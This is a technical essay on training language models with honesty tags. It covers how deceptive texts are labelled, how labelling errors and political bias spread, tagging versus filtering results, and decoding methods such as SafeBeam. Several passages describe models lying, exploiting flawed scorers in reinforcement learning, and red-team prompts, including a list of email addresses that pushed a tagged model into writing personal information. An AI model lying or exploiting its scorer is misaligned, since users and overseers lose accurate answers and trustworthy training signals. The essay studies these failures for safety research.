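Generated pairs come closest to establishing whether a text was meant to deceive. The developer has a model write an honest text and a deceptive one on the same subject, and knows which is which from the instructions. Cooney and colleagues did this with trivia questions, using 64 prompts encouraging honesty and 64 encouraging lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the truth. They warn that a role-playing model may sincerely adopt the false belief. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to call the sky green may have come to believe it,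 or may produce the words as a reflex. They found little evidence of real lying in seven existing families of such fine-tuned models.

Pairs can also contain a cue that reveals the label. DolusChat, a collection of 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies, pairs two replies to the same conversation, so the prompt doesn't reveal the label. A probe trained on it stayed at 0.90 in the role-play test but scored 0.03 in the brackets test. Von Klinski and colleagues did better with a probe trained on facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. They added questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, so that following the prompt no longer always meant telling the truth. Their probe scored at least 0.90 on role-play in all three models.

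A developer making pairs for tags should do the same by including honest texts that disobey instructions, honest texts in bad prose and deceptive texts in plain language. Otherwise the deceptive tag may come to mean "written by a model that was told to lie", which would teach the model little about deception by a marketing manager. Pairs are probably more useful for testing a labeller than as the bulk of the tagged text.

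### How errors change the tags

Take 1,000,000 statements, of which 10% are deceptive. The labeller catches 80% of the deceptive statements and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Tagged honest | Tagged deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest statements | 855,000 | 45,000 | 900,000 |
| Deceptive statements | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 875,000 | 125,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with the wrong tag | 2.3% | 36% | 6.5% |

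In general, if $d$ is the share of statements that are deceptive, $s$ the share of those that the labeller catches, and $f$ the share of honest statements that it wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{honest tag})=\frac{d(1-s)}{d(1-s)+(1-d)(1-f)}=\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.855}\approx 2.3\%$$

Few of the statements tagged honest are deceptive, mainly because most statements were honest to begin with. For the same reason, many of the statements tagged deceptive are honest, since mislabelling even a small share of such a large group adds many honest statements to the deceptive tag. If only 1% of the statements were deceptive, the same labeller would produce an honest tag with 0.2% deceptive statements and a deceptive tag with 86% honest ones.

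A developer who only runs the model under the honest tag may accept these labelling errors, although the model still learns to associate deception with whatever made the labeller flag those 45,000 honest statements, perhaps slang or an unpopular opinion. The errors matter more for the 2023 proposal to treat a high probability of a deceitful passage as a warning, because a model trained on these labels would often give that warning for honest text.

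The example also assumes a generous balanced accuracy of 0.875 for the labeller, which is higher than the medians that Cooney and colleagues' three detectors reached even on prompted lies. If the labeller instead flagged 33% of honest statements, the rate at which GPT-4o mini flagged reliable news sites, it would tag 297,000 of them as deceptive. Even if it also caught every deceptive statement, about three quarters of the text tagged as deceptive would be honest.

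### When the errors fall in one place

The 2.3% figure is an average over all topics. If the labeller's misses are spread evenly, a topic with 40,000 honest-tagged statements contains about 900 deceptive ones, and the model learns mostly from honest writers. If all 20,000 misses fall in that one topic, the average is still 2.3%, but half of the topic's honest-tagged text is deceptive, and the model learns those deceptive statements as examples of honest text.

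Deceptive writers are also more likely than honest ones to push the same claim. Of the 20,000 honest reviewers of the knee tablets, 8,000 say the tablets helped, 8,000 noticed no difference and 4,000 felt worse. All 20,000 fake reviews say the tablets helped. With the fake reviews also tagged as honest, 28,000 of the 40,000 reviews under that tag say the tablets helped, so the model gives that answer a probability of 70%. Training on the honest reviews alone would have made it 40%.

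Experiments on small models suggest that training may partly filter out scattered errors but often doesn't filter out consistent ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. The largest model in this experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59% when the errors were random and 49% when one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem.

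Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to about 3 billion parameters and varied how the wrong solutions in the training data were chosen. When the models could learn the pattern behind the choice, the correct solution's share fell from 55% to 43%. The models still favoured the truth over one false rule, for reasons Krestnikov couldn't identify. The training texts were mathematical and had no tags, so the percentages won't carry over to web text. But the results are evidence against hoping that a model will recognise consistent labelling mistakes by itself.

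Labelling mistakes are likely to be consistent, because a classifier that misses one well-written fake review will usually miss others like it. Once developers tag newly collected text, they can no longer rely on the 2023 proposal's argument that people who wrote in the past can't adapt to a classifier. A company that sells fake reviews can run drafts through similar classifiers and post the ones that pass, and all of those would get the honest tag.

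### Whose judgement the tag carries

Bias concentrates labelling errors by opinion instead of topic. Loru and colleagues found that, among news sites NewsGuard rates reliable, all three models called right-leaning sites unreliable much more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The models picked out words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" from unreliable sites, while "local news" was typical of reliable ones.

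NewsGuard's ratings are also judgements, and a critic could say that the experts, not the labeller, are biased. But if a labeller treats two sites differently when the same experts rate both reliable, politics or something correlated with it must be affecting the result.

The choice of evidence can also be politically slanted. DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT models with web search mostly cited reliable sources whose audiences lean left, even with PolitiFact excluded. They did not determine whether the cause is the model, the search system or a real link between accuracy and political leaning.

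Suppose two political camps each contribute 100,000 honest statements, and the labeller wrongly flags 5% of one camp's and 30% of the other's as deceptive. The text tagged honest then includes 95,000 statements from the first camp and 70,000 from the second, a moderate imbalance. But of the 35,000 honest statements tagged deceptive, 30,000 come from the second camp. This encourages the model to treat that camp's vocabulary as a sign of lying, and a user who sees only its answers cannot detect the bias.

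Someone has to decide what counts as honest on contested questions, and that decision can be hard to see when it is made through a technical detail. Chandra and colleagues averaged ratings from three services, weighting MBFC at 40%, Ad Fontes Media at 35% and NewsGuard at 25%, and choosing those weights meant judging how much to trust each service. A developer who uses one service's ratings leaves the decision to that service, and a developer who uses a model leaves it to whoever shaped the model's opinions. Publishing the labelling rules would be more candid, though there are some questions that no labeller can settle.

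### Finding the errors

A random spot check can miss a concentrated error. If auditors draw 1,000 honest-tagged statements from the example above, about 46 will come from the bad topic, and about 23 of those will be deceptive. The auditors will report an error rate of 2.3% and have little reason to look further. If they instead draw 100 statements from each topic, about 50 of those from the bad topic will be deceptive, which makes the problem easy to see. Loru and colleagues used the same idea to find the political bias. They drew 40 sites for each combination of political leaning and rating so that the most common kind of site wouldn't dominate the results, and they repeated the draw 10,000 times.

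The auditors need better information than the labeller had, or they will repeat its mistakes. One source is text later found to be deceptive, such as a paper retracted for fraud or a company's statements before a conviction. The developer can give the labeller the original text without the outcome and count how often it assigns the honest tag. These cases include only deception that was discovered, so the labeller's true miss rate is probably higher.

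Comparing labellers takes less work. If two labellers each miss 20% of deceptive statements and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4%. Tagging a statement deceptive whenever either labeller flags it would cut the misses in the example from 20,000 to 4,000, but would raise the number of honest statements wrongly flagged from 45,000 to 87,750. A developer could also leave disputed statements untagged and send a sample of them to human reviewers, starting with the topics where the labellers disagree most.

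Two labellers with the same blind spot would still miss all 20,000, and their agreement would look reassuring. Loru and colleagues tested models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, and all three leaned the same way on right-leaning sites. A second labeller helps most when it uses evidence other than the words that fooled the first, such as payment records that reveal a paid review.

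## Training on tagged text

With the labels in hand, the developer writes the tags into the corpus and trains the model in the usual way. The loss still adds up how improbable the model found each token, but the model now makes every prediction with the tag $c$ in front of it:

$$L(x,c)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$$

Training strengthens whatever improves prediction, so the model learns to use a tag only where the tag helps it predict the next token. The formula does not otherwise require the model to use the tag.

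### When a tag lowers the loss

In the example of Australia's capital, 77 of 100 documents said Canberra. A model without tags can't get its average loss on the city's name below 0.78 bits (using base-2 logarithms). A model with tags can get down to 0.19 bits on the honest documents and 0.88 on the unreliable ones, or 0.40 on average across all 100. Using the tags lowers the average loss by 0.38 bits, so training pushes the model to use them.

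In general, the most that a tag can save on the $i$-th token, on average, is

$$I(X_i;C\mid X_{<i})=H(X_i\mid X_{<i})-H(X_i\mid X_{<i},C)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the lowest average loss that any model could reach. The saving is zero when the preceding words already give away everything the tag implies about the next one. Suppose all 30 unreliable documents, and no others, open with the banner "What they won't tell you". A model that has read the banner can give Sydney 70% without any tag, so training gives it no push to use the tag at that point. If the developer later puts the honest tag in front of a text with that banner, the model may well go by the banner.

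The tag would still help the model predict the banner itself, because the tag comes first. For the same reason, a tag can be useful even if a classifier derived it from the text alone. The classifier processes the whole sentence before assigning the tag, so a tag for insults helps the model predict an insult it hasn't yet reached.

The tag can reduce the model's total loss on a text only slightly, by at most $H(C)$, the uncertainty about the tag itself. If 10% of documents are deceptive, that is 0.47 bits per document. The model's loss on a 1,000-token document might be 3,000 bits, so the tag can reduce it by less than 0.02%. Separate tags on 50 sentences could reduce it by up to 50 times as much, which may partly explain why Korbak and colleagues got substantially better results from tagging sentences than from tagging documents.

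Another difficulty with honesty tags is that liars try to write what honest people write. Suppose 200 people advertise used cars. Of the 100 honest sellers, 80 write that the car has never been in a crash and 20 admit to one, while all 100 deceptive sellers write that it never has. The tag saves only 0.11 bits per ad on average, and the model learns to admit to a crash 20% of the time under the honest tag, compared with 10% without tags. If deceptive writers as a group wrote the same things as honest writers, in the same proportions, the model would learn nothing from the tag, even with perfect labels.

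### The good and bad tags of 2023

The honesty proposal is based on an experiment that Korbak and colleagues published in 2023. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens, a very small scale even then. They chose three kinds of unwanted text that a program can score with little compute.

| | Offensive text | Personal information | Code style |
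|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection | The same | 1.5 million Python files |
| What gets a tag | Each sentence | Each sentence | Each line |
| Scorer | Detoxify, a classifier trained on rated comments | Scrubadub, which looks for names, emails, phone numbers and the like | pycodestyle, which checks code against PEP 8, Python's style guide |
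| Score | Probability that the text is toxic | Items found per character | Violations per character |
| Highest score that still earns a "good" tag | 0.00056 | 0 | 0 |

The thresholds were strict. One email address made a sentence bad, as did a 0.1% chance of toxicity.

The researchers put a "good" or "bad" token in front of each segment and trained the model to predict the tags along with the text. For a document with segments $x^1$ to $x^m$ the loss was

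$$L=-\log p(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\ldots,c^m,x^m)$$

A model trained this way generates tags along with its text. When using the model, the researchers therefore started it with the good tag and set the probability of the bad tag to zero. During training, they left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability with almost no increase in unwanted output. They suspected that untagged text would be unfamiliar to a model trained only on tagged text.

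They compared tagging with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways to use the same scores:

- Filtering deletes documents with a poor average score and repeats the remaining ones until the model has seen 3.32 billion tokens.
- Unlikelihood training handles good segments as usual but lowers the probability of the tokens in bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's contribution to the loss by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the negative of the score in the table and $\beta$ sets how much it matters.
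- Advantage-weighted regression replaces $R$ with $R-V$, where $V$ is the model's own prediction of the score, so a segment counts for more if it is better than expected.

Reward-weighted regression only mildly downweights low-reward text. In the toxicity runs, $\beta$ was 1 and $R$ lay between −1 and 0, so a sentence the classifier scored as certainly toxic still counted 37% as much as a clean one ($e^{-1}\approx 0.37$). The model therefore still learned to write insults, though somewhat more slowly.

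### What the tags achieved

To measure unwanted output, the researchers had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and ran the same scorers on them. Toxicity scores averaged 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the tagged one, about a thirteenth as high. With tags or filtering, the scores were still falling when training ended, so longer training would probably have lowered them further.

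They measured general ability in several ways, including Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3 and scores on GLUE. The KL divergence measures how badly a model predicts text written by GPT-3, a much larger model. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests, and a model is fine-tuned on each test before taking it. The table gives average GLUE scores for the models from the two text tasks.

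| Method | Effect on unwanted output | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | None | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Tags | Large on all three tasks | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Large, and better than tags on code style | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Large on toxicity, slight on the other two | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | Slight | 66.0 | 72.7 |
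| Reward-weighted | Slight | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Differences of less than a point here are mostly within the variation between repeated runs, so tags reduced these models' GLUE scores little or not at all. A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward-weighting on toxicity lost most of the benefit of pretraining. Tags were also the only method that no other method beat on both unwanted output and KL divergence in any of the three tasks.

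Results on code were less favourable. On HumanEval, a test in which models write short programs, nearly every method that used the scores did worse than ordinary pretraining. Only filtering matched it, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Tags did no better than filtering or either of the weighted methods. Measured by KL divergence, however, filtering reduced ability on code the most. The two measures may differ because KL divergence favours a model that writes like the reference model, even when the reference model writes untidy code. Korbak and colleagues warn that it favours models trained without constraints.

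They also tested the models with prompts designed to draw out bad text. Another OpenAI model, InstructGPT, wrote these prompts over ten rounds, modelling new ones on those that had worked best. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged models' average scores stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary models'. But the tagged models' scores rose every round, and the researchers saw no sign of them levelling off.

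The averages also hide some bad individual cases. Korbak and colleagues list the most effective prompts they found against each model, with the average score of the replies.

| Task | Worst prompt against the ordinary model | Worst prompt against the tagged model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On two of the three tasks, code and personal information, the single worst prompt did more damage to the tagged model. The comparison for code is unreliable because the score included the prompt itself, and the worst prompt was a very untidy line. For personal information, the score covered only the reply. The worst prompt there was a list of five email addresses, and the tagged model answered with about one item of personal information every 17 characters, even though it had the good tag in front and could not write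 the bad one. These results could satisfy a developer who wants a model that rarely lies, but they should not satisfy one who needs a model that no user can talk into lying.

### Tags throughout, or only at the end

Most developers train a model on unlabelled text first and correct it afterwards. To test whether this works as well as using tags from the start, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models after 50% or 90% of their training and used tags only for the rest. On personal information, the model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013, or about one item per 770 characters. The model with tags for the second half scored 0.0018, and the one with tags for the last tenth scored 0.0023. Under attack, the fully tagged model took ten rounds to reach the score that a model tagged only later reached after one.

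Their forum post suggests an explanation they call the Fresh Start Hypothesis, which is that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They say they don't have strong evidence for it, and at least two other explanations could account for the experiment's result.

One explanation is that the fully tagged model may have done better simply because it was trained on more tagged text. All the models were trained on the same total number of tokens, but the fully tagged model got twice as many tagged tokens as the half-tagged one and about ten times as many as the last. The other explanation is that adding two new tokens to a half-trained model disrupted it. Its output and general ability were worse for about the first 100 million tokens, which is close to a third of the shorter run. A fairer test would put the tag tokens in the vocabulary from the beginning and give every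 model the same amount of tagged text.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the reinforcement learning that developers now rely on. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because their results were worse than with supervised fine-tuning. Other researchers have since got it to work very well. However, even the shorter run used a tenth of the training budget for correction, far more than the 0.1% to 1.6% in the fine-tuning examples that Korbak and colleagues cite, so the comparison favored late correction in that respect.

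Later work with a larger model suggests the same. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a tag for potentially unsafe text to train a model of 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as in the earlier work. It reports that when a model learned the link between the tag and harmful text only in fine-tuning, further fine-tuning on harmless data broke that link. If the same is true of honesty, this is a reason to teach an honesty tag early.

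### Why honesty is a harder property to tag

In all three tasks, a program could score a segment from its text alone, because an insult, an email address or a missing space after a comma is visible there. It could not score the fake tablet review this way, because that requires knowing something about the writer or the world.

The personal-information scorer counted strings that look like phone numbers and could not tell a real person's number from an invented one. This shortcut is tolerable for privacy, since a model that never writes anything like a phone number can't leak one. It is dangerous for honesty, because a scorer that looks for the usual signs of sincerity will give a good tag to any text that has them, honest or not, and the model will learn to produce those signs.

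The researchers' method of testing would then hide the problem, because they scored the finished models with the same programs that had assigned the tags. Any kind of text a program mislabeled in training, it would also mislabel in the test. This is a small worry for toxicity, since a person can read the samples and see whether they are rude. But someone checking 4,096 samples for honesty would find that they all looked sincere, unless they already knew the facts. A test of honesty would have to compare what the model says with what it believes, as Ren and colleagues did when they asked models the same question with and without a reason to lie.

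Of the three tasks, code style is the most like honesty in one way, because whether a line breaks the rules can depend on the lines before it. It is also the only task where filtering reduced unwanted output more than tags did. I wouldn't put much weight on that single result, because the code models also differed from the others in several ways.

The method suits honesty in one respect, because it doesn't reward the model for exploiting the scorer. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, so if the scorer makes mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them. A model trained on tags imitates text that passed the threshold and gains nothing by exceeding it. Korbak and colleagues make this argument in their post, and add that the model can't influence its own training data, because people wrote all of it beforehand. The model still learns from the labeller's mistakes,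 but training doesn't reward it for finding new ones.

A tag can also work without anyone scoring sentences. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained on text with its web address in front. Such a model wrote less toxic text on Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test when it was given Wikipedia's address. An ordinary model also improved when given the address, but by less. Wikipedia has few insults and few lies, so its address might make a model somewhat more honest too. But the model would be imitating an encyclopedia, which doesn't include most situations where an assistant is likely to lie, such as reporting on its own work.

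### Tagging the lies or deleting them

If a developer can identify deceptive text, deleting it looks simpler than tagging it. In the Australian capital example, deleting the 30 unreliable documents leaves 68 that say Canberra and 2 that say Sydney, which gives the same 97% as the honest tag. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes alignment as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people want. Conditioning on the honest tag gives, by definition, the distribution of the text that has it, which is why the percentages match. With unlimited data and perfect learning, a tagged model given only the honest tag would therefore produce the same distribution of text as a filtered model given no prompt.

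Tagging and filtering differ because data are limited and because a model usually continues existing text. Deceptive text also contains useful information, such as the grammar in a scam email or the names of real towns and generals in a propaganda leaflet. A model trained with tags can learn from all of this, while a model trained on filtered data must do without it or train on the remaining text again. In the 2023 experiment, the filter dropped whole documents, including their clean sentences, which probably explains some of the filtered model's loss of ability.

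A model also has to deal with other people's lies, such as when a user pastes in a phishing email and asks whether it is safe to answer. A tagged model has seen many examples of such text labeled as deceptive, while a filtered model would have seen none. The tagged model has also seen honest text follow deceptive text, as when a newspaper quotes a fraudster and then explains the fraud. It needs to make the same transition when it replies to a message full of falsehoods.

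The evidence from harmful text supports this concern. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Some were trained on harmful material that had been rewritten, with refusals and warning tags added, and one was trained only on safe text. Before any fine-tuning and with ordinary sampling, the safe-text model was the most likely to complete harmful prompts. It averaged 36.1% on seven ability tests, against 37.2% for a model trained with the safety measures from the start. Most of that gap came from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, on which the scores were 6.0% and 12.7%. Sam and colleagues combined several measures, so the results can't be attributed to the tags alone, but they are evidence against the idea that a model is safest if it is never trained on harmful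 text.

There is also strong evidence that filtering can make a model ignorant of a subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, filtering was equivalent on medical text to cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000, and the effect grew with model size. Filtering also worked with noisy labels, given enough compute, and the researchers could still train the filtered models to behave as intended on medical questions.

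I doubt that filtering out lies could make a capable model unable to tell an ordinary one, though, because lying is not mainly a matter of knowledge. A model that has never read about a disease can't describe its treatment, but any model that knows Australia's capital is Canberra needs only a reason to write "Sydney" instead. Even if the developer deleted every actual lie, the model would still learn what lying is from novels, court reports and history books. Filtering might make it worse at specialized deception, such as writing a convincing invoice scam, because that takes know-how that honest text seldom spells out.

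The main objection to tagging is that it trains the model to produce the unwanted text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) points out that models trained with control tokens first learn to generate this text and only afterwards have it suppressed. An attacker who gets around the suppression can still make the model generate it. The list of email addresses that defeated the good tag in 2023 is a small example of this weakness.

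Exposure alone may also do harm. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems made models misbehave more, while adding documents about well-behaved ones cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Those documents had no honesty tags. Nobody knows whether the bad examples would have done the same damage if they had carried a deceptive tag and the model had then been run under an honest one. Testing this would take few resources and would address the central disagreement. If the damage disappears, tagging is much the better option, but if it remains, the deceptive text is affecting the model in a way that the tag doesn't control.

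Labelling errors also have different effects under filtering and tagging. If the labeller wrongly flags an honest statement, filtering loses the information in it, while tagging keeps the information but trains the model to associate it with deception. If the labeller is biased against one political camp, a filtered model is trained on less of that camp's text, while a tagged model is trained to treat the camp's statements as deceptive. Filtering is unfair to the camp and tagging is worse, so with such a labeller it is safer to leave doubtful text untagged than to delete or tag it.

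A developer could also rewrite the bad text. Maini and colleagues had a language model turn harmful web pages into safe ones that kept the information. An image-gallery page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. Combining rewriting, refusals, filtering and tags cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to about 8%. For honesty, a developer could turn a fake review into an article about how fake reviews work. Rewriting needs a reliable labeller even more than tagging does. If the labeller wrongly marks the review by the customer with sore knees as fake, the corpus will contain a fluent article, under the honest tag, that calls her a fraud.

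A mixture of tagging and deleting is probably best. A model needs varied examples to learn to recognize phishing emails, but after millions of near-copies, another one gives it more practice at writing them without adding much understanding. A developer could delete most of these emails and keep a varied sample under the deceptive tag. The developer could also tag, rather than delete, deceptive text that contains information found nowhere else, such as wartime propaganda or a perjurer's testimony.

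## How much text to tag, where to put the tags and when to start

Tagging more of the corpus doesn't always make a model better. A model trained only on tagged text does badly when someone uses it without a tag, so some of the training text should stay untagged.

### Leaving some text untagged

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes an experiment that used web addresses as tags. A Princeton team trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, putting each document's website name before its text. They then tested the models on ten sets of questions without giving them any address.

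| Documents that carried an address in training | Average score without an address |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| All | 50.3 |
| 90%, mixed with the others throughout | 56.4 |
| All in the first 90% of training, none in the last 10% | 56.7 |

Two of the ten tests account for about three quarters of the fall to 50.3. The score dropped from 64.8 to 37.2 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and from 42.7 to 28.8 on the harder of two science tests. The likely reason is that untagged text differs from what such a model was trained on, a problem Korbak and colleagues suspected when they left some sentences untagged.

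The team calls the schedule in the last row Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown, or MeCo. In the cooldown, the model continues training on new documents without addresses, and its learning rate keeps falling as before. A cooldown of 20% worked about as well as one of 10%, while 30% lowered the average to 56.2. Throughout training, the loss counts only the documents' tokens, because also training the model to predict the addresses slightly hurt its scores.

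An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo saved a third of the data and computation. The team ran each experiment only once. Repeating the last tenth of ordinary training on different documents moved the average by about 0.1, so MeCo's one-point gain is probably real, but its advantage over simply mixing in untagged documents is less certain.

Honesty tags probably wouldn't save as much data, because there are so few of them. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) gave models a score for each document's educational value. With the fine-grained score placed before each document, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. When they rounded the score to one of three levels, the benefit disappeared. The Princeton team also found that MeCo worked equally well when a random string replaced each address, so the savings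 seem to come from showing the model which documents belong together. Four honesty tags would divide the web into four huge groups, which would give the model much less information.

Broad tags can still be good for control. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses made a model's predictions improve faster during training, but it cites evidence that topic and format labels control a model's writing better. The case for honesty tags therefore shouldn't depend on reducing the amount of training data needed.

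The addresses also kept their effect through the cooldown, when the model trained on 16 billion tokens without them. Tested on CommonsenseQA without worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model answered 54.7% of questions correctly with no address, 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. This is some evidence that honesty tags would also keep their effect through a cooldown without tags.

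The results on truthfulness are less encouraging. For TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the team gave the models a made-up address for a fact-checking site. This raised the MeCo model's score from 38.5 to 40.1 and the ordinary model's by slightly more, from 35.2 to 37.1. Without an address, MeCo did better than ordinary training at 1.6 billion parameters but worse at 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion. A tag based on the writer's honesty might do better than an address, but a developer can't assume that a tag that improves general knowledge will also stop a model from repeating myths.

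### When a user leaves the tag out

Most of the Princeton team's tests put five worked examples before each question, and these give the model plenty of clues about what kind of text to write. Many users type only one short question. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that models trained with metadata can do much worse on short prompts.

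The researchers used artificial text so that they would know its hidden properties exactly. They generated it with context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols. They started with one symbol and replaced every symbol with two or three others, five times over, which gives strings of 32 to 243 symbols. At each step they picked one of two sets of rules at random, so a string could come from any of 32 grammars. The metadata were labels recording these five choices.

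They then trained small models that differed in how many of the five labels came before a string. In half of the training strings, blanks replaced the labels. In the main test, every model got blanks followed by the opening of a string, and had to finish the string without breaking the rules. The table shows the share of strings that each model finished correctly.

| Labels in training | 5-symbol opening | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
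|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

With openings of 25 or 50 symbols, the models trained with labels did about as well as the model trained without them, or slightly better. With five symbols, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' activations. After five symbols, the classifiers did no better than chance on the three-label and five-label models. After 50 or 100 symbols, most of the gap between these models and the one trained without labels had closed.

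They explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts. For honesty tags, with a prompt $x$, a reply $y$ and a tag $c$, it would be

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(y\mid x,c)\,p(c\mid x)$$

Training with tags makes it easier to learn $p(y\mid x,c)$, how each kind of writer would continue the text. But when the tag is present, the model isn't trained to infer $p(c\mid x)$, which kind of writer wrote the text.

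Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia without the honest tag, and the wording of the question makes an honest continuation 90% likely. With the earlier figures, a model that uses the wording as a cue answers Canberra with a probability of $0.9\times0.97+0.1\times0.30$, or 90%. A model that can't infer anything from such a short prompt may instead use the overall mix of 70% honest and 30% unreliable text, which gives 77%. Omitting the tag could therefore give the user worse answers than including it, and possibly worse answers than a model trained without tags would give.

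Including untagged text doesn't fully solve this problem, which occurred even though half of the strings in the experiment had no labels. A developer who watches only the training loss could also miss it. When Higuchi and colleagues tested the models without labels, the models' losses differed by less than 0.001 at every position measured. One wrong symbol can spoil a whole string, but it is still surprising that models with such similar losses scored 81% and 0%. The result is therefore better evidence that the risk exists than of how large it is. The risk may also be smaller for honesty tags, because four tags carry as much information as two of the study's labels, and one label did little harm on average.

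The effect of leaving out the tag also depends on which documents had no tag in training. If a developer leaves only doubtful texts untagged, the model will learn that a missing tag goes with doubtful text, and a user who forgets the tag will get doubtful text. Giving those texts an "unknown" tag avoids this. The Princeton team did something similar when it kept only the most common web addresses and marked the remaining 58% of the text "unknown". The model still averaged 56.4, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training.

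### Before or after the text

When the tag comes at the end of a document, the model has to judge the text it has just read. Fan and colleagues found that the three-level quality score, which hadn't helped at the front, did help when they put it at the end and trained the model to predict it. That model needed 80 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The final average rose only slightly, from 46.7 to 47.1.

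An honesty tag at the end might similarly teach a model to recognise deception, but it would give the developer nothing to insert before a reply. *Beyond Safe Data* describes another way to teach judgement, by inserting short comments on safety at regular points in the training text. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way became better at classifying text as safe or unsafe, and attacks on them succeeded less often.

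Training software splits long documents and packs short ones together, so a tag placed only at the start of a document can be missing from its later pieces or influence the next document. Fan and colleagues repeated the metadata on every piece of a long document; otherwise, the later chapters of a novel would have no fiction tag. The Princeton team prevented its models from using one document to predict the next, mainly because this made training faster and improved the ordinary model's scores. This restriction would also stop a deceptive tag from influencing an honest document packed after it.

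Adding more metadata to an honesty tag may not help. When Fan and colleagues gave a model both the web address and the fine-grained quality score, it learned faster at first but eventually performed about as well as a model given neither.

### Scattering a warning through the text

A developer can also put tags inside the text. Maini and colleagues did this with a special token that marks potentially unsafe content. They inserted it only in unsafe passages, at random positions amounting to 5% of each passage's length, or about 50 times per 1,000 tokens. They also tried 3% and 10%, but attacks succeeded least often at 5%.

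The model learns to predict this warning token like any other, so the token becomes more probable when the text looks unsafe. This would suit deception in one way, because the labeller only needs to know that a passage is deceptive, not which sentence makes it so.

Maini and colleagues use the warning to steer the model with a method called SafeBeam. It builds on beam search, in which a program develops several versions of a reply side by side. At each step, SafeBeam does the following:

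1. It extends each version with several likely next tokens.
2. For each extended version, it gets from the model the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. It discards the half of the versions with the highest warning probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps a fixed number that the model considers most probable, and repeats the process.

When the reply is finished, the program returns the most probable version. The example below shows how SafeBeam might be adapted for honesty, using a reply about the knee tablets. The probabilities are invented, and the program keeps two versions of the reply at each step.

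| Version so far | Probability of this text | Probability that a warning comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They completely cured" | 30% | 2.0% | Discarded |
| "Everyone who tried" | 25% | 1.2% | Discarded |
| "Some users reported" | 20% | 0.4% | Kept |
| "The trial found" | 10% | 0.2% | Kept |

SafeBeam chooses the less probable openings because they look safer. But it always keeps half of the versions and discards the rest, even if all of them are honest or all are deceptive. It also looks only one token ahead. It would do little about a sentence such as "I have never crashed this car", which reads the same whether or not the writer means to mislead.

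The probability of a warning is also a poor measure of danger by itself. If each position in an unsafe passage has a 5% chance of a warning, the chance of no warning in 60 positions is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. A model can therefore learn that a long stretch without warnings is probably safe. But the developer keeps warnings out of the model's replies, so a long deceptive reply could look safer as it goes on. SafeBeam can still work because it only compares versions with one another. A developer using the probability as an alarm, as the 2023 proposal suggests, would have to correct for this effect.

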